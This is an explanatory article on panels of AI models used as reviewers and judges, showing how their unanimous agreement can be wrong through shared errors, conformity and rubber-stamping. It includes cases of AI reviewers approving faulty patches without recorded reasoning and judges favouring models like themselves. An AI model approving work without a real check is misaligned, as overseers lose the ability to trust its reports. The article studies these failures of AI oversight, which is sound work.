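# Can AI models audit each other's consensus? Assigned dissent, excluded options and false agreement in model panels

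## Panels of AI models and the errors they are meant to catch

A panel of AI models is two or more models, or copies of one model, that judge the same item and have their judgments combined into one result. The item may be an answer to a question, a research plan, a text that might break a safety rule, or a change to a computer program. Software teams have taken up panels readily because AI now writes code faster than people can read it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that its code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year and that review became the bottleneck. A team that cannot read every change closely can have several models review each one and treat their agreement as a sign that the change is sound.

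Models can agree and still be wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) review patches, or proposed code changes, to Django, a framework for building websites. AI agents had written the patches to fix reported problems, and every patch passed the ordinary tests. Each model reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering. Two of the patches failed a stronger set of tests and still counted as wrong after the researchers rechecked their labels. All three models approved both patches at every setting, for a total of 18 approvals. The researchers' own script also missed the failures at first, because Django printed them only in the summary at the end of its test log.

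A comparable failure reached users earlier in the year. On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code, its programming tool, that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug made the tool clear it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. When engineers later ran the company's AI reviewer on the same change, with enough of the surrounding code to judge it, the reviewer found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not using the older Opus 4.6.

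### How a panel works

Each member of a panel is a language model judge, which is an ordinary language model prompted to assess an item against given criteria and reply in a required form, such as a score, a list of faults, or pass or fail. The judges in the Django experiment received the text of the reported problem and the code with the patch applied. They could open files, run commands and write their own tests, and their instructions allowed a fail only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. In their review of earlier work, Shen and colleagues note that strong models agree with human preferences on open-ended answers about as well as people agree with each other. That earlier work also found that an answer's length and position in the prompt bias judges, and that judges favour their own answers.

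In the simplest panel, each model judges the item without seeing the other replies, and a fixed rule, such as majority vote or a veto by any one model, combines the verdicts. Star Chamber, an open-source tool from Mozilla.ai, works this way by default. It sends the same code to Claude, GPT and Gemini models in parallel. Each model lists the issues it finds in a fixed format so that software can match them by location and category. Issues that all the models raise count as consensus and go to the top of the report. An issue that only one model raises stays in the report as an individual observation. *The Star Chamber* (Mozilla.ai, 2026) says such an observation "may be a specialised insight, or may be noise", and the developer decides what to do with it.

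The tool's author found that consensus issues are almost always worth fixing, and cites a review of Star Chamber's own code that turned up several real problems. This is one person's experience, and it covers only faults that the models raised. It doesn't show how many faults all three models missed, which are the ones that matter when a team treats silence as approval.

In other panels the models discuss the item over several rounds. Star Chamber has an optional debate mode, in which every model receives an anonymous summary of the previous round and then reviews the code again. pAI/MSc (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026), a research system that turns a hypothesis into a draft paper, uses a more elaborate version for tasks such as literature review and experiment design. Its "counsel" consists of three models, by default Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each writes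 a draft in its own copy of the workspace, the three criticise one another's drafts, and a fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes the version that goes forward.

The fourth model is not allowed to settle a disagreement by majority vote, because the designers expect that to produce the blandest option. It has to address the point in dispute and explain why it chose one side. The drawback is that a single model, from the same family as one of the debaters, makes the final decision. The designers have not yet measured the counsel's effect on the quality of a paper. The counsel costs 50 to 200 dollars a run, compared with 10 to 40 dollars for the basic pipeline with a typeset paper.

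In a third arrangement, one model does the work and others inspect it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compares this to a human team in which a second engineer decides whether to ship, edit or reject a change. It measures success by whether the final program is more correct than the first draft, and separately counts what the reviewer fixed and what it broke. Anthropic's Code Review product uses a team of agents as the reviewer. The agents search a change for bugs in parallel, check the suspected bugs to filter out false ones, and rank the rest by severity. They therefore settle disagreements over bugs within the system, and developers never see findings that fail the check. A human still has to approve the change. Anthropic reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the product's findings as incorrect, which is evidence about false alarms but not about how many bugs the agents miss.

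### Three causes of empty agreement

Wrong unanimity occurs when every member of a panel gives the same wrong answer. The models may share a mistake, they may copy one another, or they may not have checked at all, and a remedy for one of these problems will not necessarily fix the others. People often call the result false consensus or groupthink, whatever the cause. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, partly distinguishes the causes by separating errors that agents have in common from errors that spread when agents move towards an apparent consensus.

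**Shared error** is the same mistake made by several models that have not seen each other's answers. Models that learned from similar data, or that work from the same prompt, tend to make the same mistakes. They can also match in trivial choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model began work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), an account of a month-long search for software flaws with teams of AI agents, reports that three agents independently misread the byte order in the same technical specification. In another part of the search, a model from a different family found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from a single family had approved.

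Keeping the models apart does not prevent shared errors. The Django reviewers worked in sealed containers and could not influence one another, yet they approved the same two bad patches. When the most common answer is wrong, voting can make matters worse by discarding the correct minority answer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) calls this the "popularity trap", a term from Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen.

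**Conformity** is a model's move to an answer because its peers gave it. The extra vote adds no evidence even when the answer is right, because the model would also have followed its peers to a wrong one. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) had six models judge whether items from six safety datasets were harmful. Each model answered alone, then again after a peer either gave the wrong label or stayed silent. Even with a silent peer, the models flagged an average of 56.5% of the harmless items, and the majority vote flagged 43.0%. When the peer gave the wrong label, the average rose to 87.5% and the majority vote flagged every harmless item. All six models had received the same message before they voted, so they did not have to persuade each other.

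Conformity is also hard to spot from outside. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a reviewer model that proposed too many weak findings and a critic model that then confirmed them, which looks exactly like independent validation. Detecting conformity requires comparing a model's answer alone with its answer after seeing its peers' responses, so a panel that keeps no first answers cannot check for it. The Star Chamber author reports that models in debate mode regularly change position, and considers this the best argument for debate because the models have met arguments they had not considered. That may be why they change position, but conformity would produce the same shifts.

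**Rubber-stamping** is approval without a real check. Shen and colleagues found probable cases of it at the low setting, where Opus approved 18 patches without any recorded reasoning. Every review without recorded reasoning, from any of the models, ended in a pass. Opus's approvals were right more often on these patches (12 of 18) than on those it had reasoned about (21 of 52). According to Anthropic's guidance, a model on a low setting may skip reasoning on problems it judges simple, and perhaps many of these patches were simple. The other 6 were wrong, and nothing in the verdicts set them apart. Only the log of what the reviewer did can show that an approval was a rubber stamp. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem in people who supervise AI agents and face so many requests for approval that their review becomes a reflex.

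Groupthink, in its original sense, covers only conformity. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis developed the idea in the early 1970s to explain how close circles of advisers had reached disastrous decisions, including the American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs. Janis argued that members of a close-knit group may want harmony so much that they stop examining the alternatives. They keep their doubts to themselves and pressure anyone who objects, and some act as "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information. This requires members to know what the others think, so the term does not cover models that make the same mistake in separate containers or a lone reviewer that approves without looking.

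*GILCID*, a framework for measuring groupthink in groups of language models, stays close to this meaning. It tracks whether views become more extreme during sustained interaction, whether minorities fall silent and how strong the pressure to conform is. Its experiments found dynamics like those in human groups, but they do not establish that the models have anything like the wish for harmony that Janis described. Reid and colleagues explain conformity without such a wish, arguing that developers train models to be agreeable to users and that the habit carries over to other agents.

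### The four outcomes of a review

An item is either flawed or sound, and a reviewer either flags it or passes it. The table gives the counts of these four outcomes for Opus 5.5 at the medium setting on the 90 patches in the main Django experiment.

| | Reviewer flags the item | Reviewer passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is flawed** (55) | Detection: 29 | Miss: 26 |
| **Item is sound** (35) | False alarm: 2 | Correct pass: 33 |

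The detection rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, here 29 of 55, or 53%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags as flawed, here 2 of 35, or 6%. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer could catch every flaw by flagging every item, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none.

How much an approval can be trusted also depends on the share of flawed items among those reviewed. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. Out of 600 such patches, 100 would be wrong and 500 sound, and at the rates above Opus would approve about 47 of the wrong ones and 471 of the sound ones. Review would therefore raise the share of sound patches modestly, from 83% of all those submitted to about 91% of those approved.

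These counts may include some reasonable approvals as misses. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that coded the data judged that the reported problem did not require the behaviour the stronger test checks. Reviewers also sometimes described the defect but passed the patch anyway, as they did in 111 of the 290 approvals of wrong patches across all models and settings. A panel that combines only the verdicts loses that information.

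The same two rates apply to a panel, where they depend on the rule for combining votes. Opus at the medium setting and Haiku at the high setting both rejected 22 of the 55 wrong patches. Only Opus rejected another 7, and only Haiku another 5. A panel of these two that rejects a patch when either objects would catch 34, or 62%, but it would also raise between 4 and 6 false alarms on the 35 sound patches, compared with 2 for Opus by itself. If the panel required both to object, it would catch only 22. Under either rule, both models approve 21 wrong patches. If their misses were unrelated, the expected number would be about 13. Because their misses overlap more than that, the two judges amount to fewer than two effective votes (the number of independent judges that would carry as much information).

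A panel can also agree unanimously on a false alarm. In Agarwal's search, ten dedicated reviewers confirmed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software responds to altered ones. Agarwal traces the error to an assumption all the agents had made about what a valid-looking message reveals. A fresh copy of the model compiled the library and ran three test cases, in which the two wrong keys returned identical values and so gave an attacker no useful information.

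Two remedies are meant to make a panel look harder before it agrees. The first is a red-team seat, a place on the panel for a member instructed to look for reasons the emerging answer is wrong. In the first stage of Agarwal's final procedure, two agents hold such seats. They receive the claim that a flaw exists, without the argument for it, and try to refute it. The second remedy is an exclusion list, which records the options the panel ruled out and why. Agarwal's procedure has something close to one, since agents starting a new round of searching learn which suspected flaws earlier reviewers rejected and why.

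## What agreement proves when judges are not independent

Opus and Haiku missed the same faulty Django patches more often than they would have if their errors were independent. How much this overlap lowers a panel's accuracy depends on how accurate the panel would be without it. The usual benchmark is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

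Suppose a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and one of the two answers is correct. Condorcet's theorem assumes that each judge has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that the judges' errors are independent, so one judge being wrong doesn't make another more or less likely to be wrong. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

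If nine independent judges are each right 68% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time. That is the chance that at least five of them are right, found by adding the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine are right (0.19, 0.27, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.03). With three such judges, the majority would be right 76% of the time, and with twenty-five, 97%.

A unanimous verdict from the nine would be even more reliable, but it should be rare. All nine are right on about 3% of questions and all wrong on about one in 28,000, so a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) reports that twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will split, with at least two on each side, on 61% of questions, even though their majority is almost never wrong. Some disagreement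 is therefore normal in a panel that works well, and constant agreement among mediocre judges is harder to explain if they are independent.

Judges who never communicate can still violate the second premise. As the Stanford entry points out, they may share causes, such as the same evidence, the same concepts or the same distracting circumstances, that make their votes go right or wrong together. The Django reviewers, for instance, read the same problem report and came from the same developer.

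### Correlated errors and effective votes

The phi coefficient measures how far two judges err on the same items. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to records that contain only "right" and "wrong". It equals 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the judges err on exactly the same items, and it is negative when one judge tends to be right where the other is wrong. For Opus and Haiku on the wrong patches (22 caught by both, 21 missed by both, 7 caught only by Opus and 5 only by Haiku),

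phi = (22 × 21 − 7 × 5) / √(29 × 26 × 27 × 28) = 0.57,

where the numbers under the root are each model's total catches and misses.

A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, turns such correlations into effective votes. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and let v be the variance of one judge's score. If k judges are independent, the variance of their average score is v/k. If each pair has correlation phi, the sum of the scores also contains k(k − 1) shared terms of size phi × v, and the variance of the average becomes

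v × (1 + (k − 1) × phi) / k.

The number of effective votes, n_eff, is the number of independent judges whose average would vary by the same amount. Setting v/n_eff equal to the expression above gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi),

with the mean taken over all pairs of judges. On the wrong patches, Opus and Haiku together amount to about 1.3 votes.

| Mean phi | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling |
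|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The ceiling in the last column is 1 / mean phi. The denominator of the fraction equals (1 − phi) + k × phi, which is larger than k × phi whenever phi is below 1, so the fraction stays below k / (k × phi), or 1/phi, however large k becomes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for experts whose numerical estimates have correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models on one task. Their mean phi was 0.39, so the nine are worth 2.2 votes, and any larger panel with the same mean would be worth at most 2.6.

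The formula describes how much an average varies, but it isn't enough to determine how often a majority is right, because that also depends on how often three or more judges err together. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Serguei Kaniovski with showing that groups with the same individual accuracy and pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies.

Panels with the same number of effective votes can differ in how often their majority and unanimous answers are right. Suppose three judges are each right 68% of the time and every pair is uncorrelated, so the formula gives a full three votes. In one possible pattern, all three are right on 35% of questions, two on 35%, one on 31% and none on 0%. In another, all three are right on 24%, two on 65%, one on 0% and none on 10%. The majority is right 69% of the time in the first pattern and 90% in the second,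 but a unanimous answer is always right in the first and right only 71% of the time in the second. Effective votes are a good warning that a panel has fewer independent judges than its size suggests, but a team that acts on unanimous approvals also needs to measure how often those approvals are wrong.

### When unanimity lowers confidence

Under Condorcet's premises, each additional judge who agrees makes the answer more likely to be right. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that further agreement can make the answer less likely to be right if there is even a small chance that the whole procedure has failed.

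One of their cases is a police line-up. Using rates from an earlier experiment, they suppose that a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if not. They add a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased line-up, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or innocent. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three identifications out of three. It falls to about 59% after ten out of ten, because witnesses at a fair line-up are very unlikely to agree that often, so bias becomes a serious alternative explanation.

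Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant was acquitted if all the judges voted to convict. They find that the rule has a sound statistical basis, but note that the judges talked to each other and so were not independent in the way the model requires.

An invented example applies this to AI models. Suppose that 5% of yes-or-no questions are traps, on which every model gives the same wrong answer. On the other 95%, each model is independently right 80% of the time. A panel of three models is unanimously right on 0.95 × 0.8³, or 48.6%, of all questions. It is unanimously wrong by coincidence on 0.95 × 0.2³, or 0.8%, and because of traps on another 5%. A unanimous answer is therefore right in 48.6 of every 54.4 cases, or 89%.

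| Models | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 89% |
| 5 | 36% | 86% |
| 10 | 15% | 67% |
| 20 | 6% | 18% |

Adding models nearly eliminates coincidental errors, but it also makes unanimous correct answers rare, and the traps remain. Unanimous answers therefore become less reliable as the panel grows, and with fourteen or more models they are more likely to be wrong than right. The majority vote still improves, from 85% accuracy with three models to 93% with nine, and approaches 95%.

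It also follows that one dissenter can be reassuring. A nine-to-one vote cannot come from a trap, since traps fool every model, so the nine are almost certainly right. This conclusion depends heavily on traps never failing. If a trap fools each model 95% of the time, a ten-to-nil vote is right 77% of the time and a nine-to-one vote 94% of the time.

The example also assumes that all ordinary questions are equally hard, which is why ten models so seldom agree on them. If each model were right on 95% of ordinary questions, a unanimous answer from ten models would still be right 92% of the time. Real sets of questions also include many that any competent model gets right. If half the questions were that easy, unanimous answers from a very large panel would be right about 91% of the time, since there would be ten easy questions for every trap. The example also assumes that each new model falls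 for the same traps, but a model with different weaknesses might not. Finally, it assumes that the traps give no information. Gunn and colleagues show that if a failed procedure still favours the truth slightly, confidence falls for a while and then climbs again as evidence accumulates.

The reliability of a unanimous vote can vary widely with the questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 13.4% of unanimous answers were wrong on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On the much harder MedXpertQA, panels agreed unanimously in the first round on 29% of questions, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong. An error rate measured on MedQA would therefore greatly understate the risk of relying on unanimous answers on MedXpertQA.

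### Judges who share the same evidence

A panel's accuracy can reach a limit even if its members have no blind spot in common. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider jurors who all see and hear the same evidence in court. If the wind has carried an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every juror who reasons well from the evidence will lean towards guilt, and adding jurors will only make a guilty verdict more likely.

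In Condorcet's model, each vote is a separate signal about the truth. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. The votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth alone. If ten jurors have acquitted a guilty defendant, the evidence was probably misleading, and the eleventh will probably acquit too. Dietrich and List define competence as a better-than-even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. They prove that as the jury grows, the majority's verdict converges on the ideal observer's, so its chance of being correct converges on the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

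Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence points the right way 90% of the time in either case. Each juror reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time. A unanimous guilty verdict from three jurors is then right about 89% of the time, and adding more jurors can't raise that above 90%. A court that requires 95% certainty could therefore never convict based on the votes alone.

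Confidence levels off in Dietrich and List's model but falls in the trap example, because the failures produce different amounts of agreement. Dietrich and List's jurors read misleading evidence as consistently as good evidence, so unanimity is no more common with one than with the other. In the trap example, traps produce more agreement than ordinary questions do, so unanimity is a sign of a trap. Which pattern a real panel follows has to be tested, and the answer may differ between tasks.

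In code review, the evidence is whatever the models receive or can find out. Adding reviewers who see the same evidence only brings the panel closer to the best accuracy that evidence allows, while more evidence raises that limit. For example, if a bug depends on a file that none of the models can open, a fourth reviewer won't help much, but giving one reviewer the file might.

The Stanford entry gives a revised jury theorem that accounts for both problems. The theorem assumes that judges are independent once all their common causes are fixed, and that they are more often competent than not, so some questions can still mislead them. Under these assumptions, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy converges to a value below 100%, which is 95% in the trap example.

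### Hard questions and shared errors

Correlation between judges doesn't necessarily mean they lack independence, because even independent judges will err together on hard questions. Suppose the judges are fully independent on any given question, and each is right 95% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 60% of the time on the hard half. Across the whole set, phi is still 0.18, and the formula counts nine judges as only 3.7 votes.

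The objection is correct about the cause, but the panel still loses accuracy. A majority of nine of these judges is correct on 87% of the questions. If the judges had their average accuracy of 77.5% on every question, the majority would be correct on 97%. Sasahara and colleagues warn against putting an average accuracy into a formula meant for a single question.

The cause matters when deciding whether to add judges. More judges will help on a hard question where each judge is right 60% of the time, but they will make the wrong answer look more secure on a question where most judges make the same mistake.

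To separate the effect of item difficulty from other dependence between the models, Kohli simulated a panel that faced the same difficulties but voted independently in every other way. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli used their disagreement to measure difficulty. Kohli sorted 1,000 items into three levels of difficulty, estimated each model's error rates at each level, and simulated independent votes at those rates. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time and the real one 72%. Differences in difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the shortfall from full independence, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three.

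A second check shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which keeps the error rates but breaks any other link between models. Mean phi dropped from 0.39 to 0.06. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

These checks rule out difficulty for people, but a sentence that is plain to people may still confuse language models, and Kohli's method counts the resulting errors as dependence. That is probably the right way to count them for someone relying on the panel, because a human would have caught these errors and the panel did not.

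Another test compares judges' agreement with each other to their agreement with the truth. The statistic kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test assumes that both answers are equally common and that the judges are equally good at each. If two independent judges each score 0.3 against the truth on every question, they should score only 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) against each other. Varying difficulty raises their agreement with each other, but not above their agreement with the truth, as long as they do no worse than chance on any question. In the extreme case, where the judges are certain to get half the questions right and guess on the rest, both figures are 0.5. Judges who agree with each other more than with the truth must therefore share a tendency toward the wrong answer on some questions.

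*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) found this pattern when models predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Two judges that used different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the real outcomes. Chance could explain part of this gap, because a close A/B test can go either way by luck. Errors in an answer key can have the same effect in any such study, because judges who answer correctly will all appear to make the same mistake.

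Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, addressed both difficulty and the answer key by asking for rough numerical estimates. If a question is merely hard, estimates should scatter around the truth and averaging should help, but if the models share an error, their estimates will all be too high or all too low. The researchers collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small open-weight models working without extended reasoning, with each team made up of copies of one model.

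Each copy's answer was a fresh draw on the same question, so once the copies' average error on that question was subtracted, their remaining errors were essentially uncorrelated. But every copy shared that average error, which made up about 91% of the variation in error across questions. Because pooling doesn't remove a shared error, thirty copies were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones, and pooling them cut the typical error by 1.7%. Suspected mistakes in the answer key affected 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

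## How often different models make the same mistake

Thirty copies of one model share nearly all of its errors, so the natural next step is to use different models. Software engineers tried something similar with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the versions vote on each result. Knight and Leveson tested the method in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object, and each version ran on the same million test cases. Individual versions rarely failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the tests, far more than if their failures had been independent. Programmers who worked separately still made mistakes in the same places because some parts of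 the problem were hard for everyone.

Language models probably have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on overlapping text. Researchers have compared hundreds of models on the same questions without showing any model another's answers.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. Most of its data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford's Helm, with 71 models, and one run by the company Hugging Face, with 349. Two accurate models agree whenever both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

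On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question there has three wrong options, so random picks would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs matched on 42.3% of their joint errors, compared with 12.7% for random picks. One pair on Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, matched on 99.9% of their joint errors, although neither company has publicly described a link between the models.

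Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so we should expect models to agree on them more often than if they picked at random. Exam writers often include an option that catches a common misunderstanding, and two strangers might both choose it. The gap between 60% and 33% therefore doesn't show how much training has made the models alike. But a tempting wrong option damages a vote whatever the reason for its appeal. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were right were often outnumbered.

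Models can also agree on an answer marked wrong because the question is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 of its models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On seven of those 160, at least 36 models chose the same option, and some of this agreement came from mistakes in the test.

Kim and colleagues also looked for traits that predict agreement on errors. Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. This effect was large on Helm, where an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement.

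This is awkward for anyone building a panel, since teams would most like to use the strongest models. But some of the effect may come from the kinds of questions strong models get wrong. They miss few questions, and those few probably include more trick options and more errors in the answer key.

### Judges that share the errors they review

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Their score, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

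CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it gives to the options. Expected agreement is the chance that they would pick the same option if they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of ten-option questions. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 9, or 64.4%. If their observed agreement is 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or about 0.30. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independence predicts, and 1 is the maximum.

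Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. This check doesn't rule out an effect from errors in the answer key.

The researchers then tested whether similarity affects judging. Nine models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity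 and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues describe this mechanism in their data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. The pattern suggests that a judge is most likely to approve the mistakes it would have made itself. But neither study shows that making a judge less similar to the models it judges would remove the problem, because nobody knows how to do that without also changing the judge's ability.

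### Nine judges and 21 judges

Two studies measured whole panels, and their results look contradictory. Kohli tested nine judges from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 4 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On the main task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the nine judges' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B.

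The average judge scored 67.5%, so the panel did better than a judge picked at random would on average. To find the best judge, a team has to test all nine on items with known answers. After that, the other eight add almost nothing on this task, and on two related sets of sentences the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy raised the panel's score on the main task only to 72.2%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the score to 69.2%.

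All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items. That answer was right on 290 of them (90.9%) and wrong on the other 29. Nine independent judges of this accuracy would all be wrong on about one item in 25,000. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where the judges disagreed.

But this study counts any departure from the most common answer among 100 people as an error, and some of the sentences are ambiguous. All nine judges departed from that answer on 51 items. On 22 of these, fewer than half of the people had chosen the most common answer. Across all 51, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. It is harsh to call all 51 answers mistakes, so the 9% error rate on unanimous items probably overstates how often the judges were plainly wrong.

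The objection is much weaker against the finding that the judges make the same mistakes. Their errors overlapped heavily even on sentences where most people agreed. Kohli also tested them on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies and the correct choice is fixed in advance. The panel scored 92.7% and the best judge 95.5%, and the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. Part of the overlap may come from a bias towards the reply labelled A, but all nine judges had that bias, so it is also a shared error.

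Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, got a better result from a panel with almost the same number of effective votes. The Amazon researchers needed to check labels on 12,726 product descriptions. Each judge read a description and a claim about the product, then said whether the text supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open. If the title says "Silver Finish", for example, the text supports the colour silver, contradicts black and leaves the weight open. The panel had 21 configurations, made from seven models from different families with three prompts each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The majority was still right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

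| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Best panel of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% | 92.1% |
| One family, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% | 92.9% |
| Three families, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| Three families, three prompts | 9 | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| Seven families, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% | 95.2% |

With three judges, panels that mixed model families scored 1.9 points higher on average than panels that used one model with reworded prompts. Part of that gain comes from not relying on one model that may be weak, since single configurations scored as low as 76.3%. The best mixed panel beat the best single-model panel by only 0.5 points.

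The panel's lead over its best judge also comes partly from how the researchers made the answer key. For 88.9% of the products, they accepted the original label because the panel's majority agreed with it, so any judge that disagreed with the panel on these products was marked wrong. An expert reviewed 400 of them and overturned 12 labels, which implies an error rate of about 2.4% once the sample is weighted to match the full set. Correcting for this would lower the panel's accuracy by about two points. The best judge would match the panel only if it had been right on roughly three-quarters of the mislabelled products, which is unlikely because most judges chose the wrong label. The lead is therefore probably real, but may be smaller than three points.

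None of the 12 overturned labels came from the 100 unanimous cases in the sample. A true error rate of up to about 3% among unanimous cases could still produce that result by chance, but unanimity was clearly a better sign of a correct label here than on Kohli's sentences. A careful judge can find the answer to most of these questions in the product text, while the sentence task often depends on how a person would read an ambiguous phrase. Panels with similar numbers of effective votes can also gain different amounts from voting.

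### Agreement where no answer is correct

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) measures how similar models' answers are, rather than how often they make the same mistake. The researchers asked 16 models from ten families to interpret 15 fictional psychotherapy cases. Therapists can reasonably read such a case in several ways, so there was no answer key. The researchers converted each interpretation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used the similarities between them to calculate an effective number of distinct interpretations. This number would be 1 if all 16 texts were identical and 16 if they had nothing in common.

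The average was 1.69, compared with 1.43 for sixteen texts by a single model, so using different models added about a quarter of a distinct text. This difference slightly understates the benefit, because the single model's prompts listed the possible therapies in different orders, which also added some variety.

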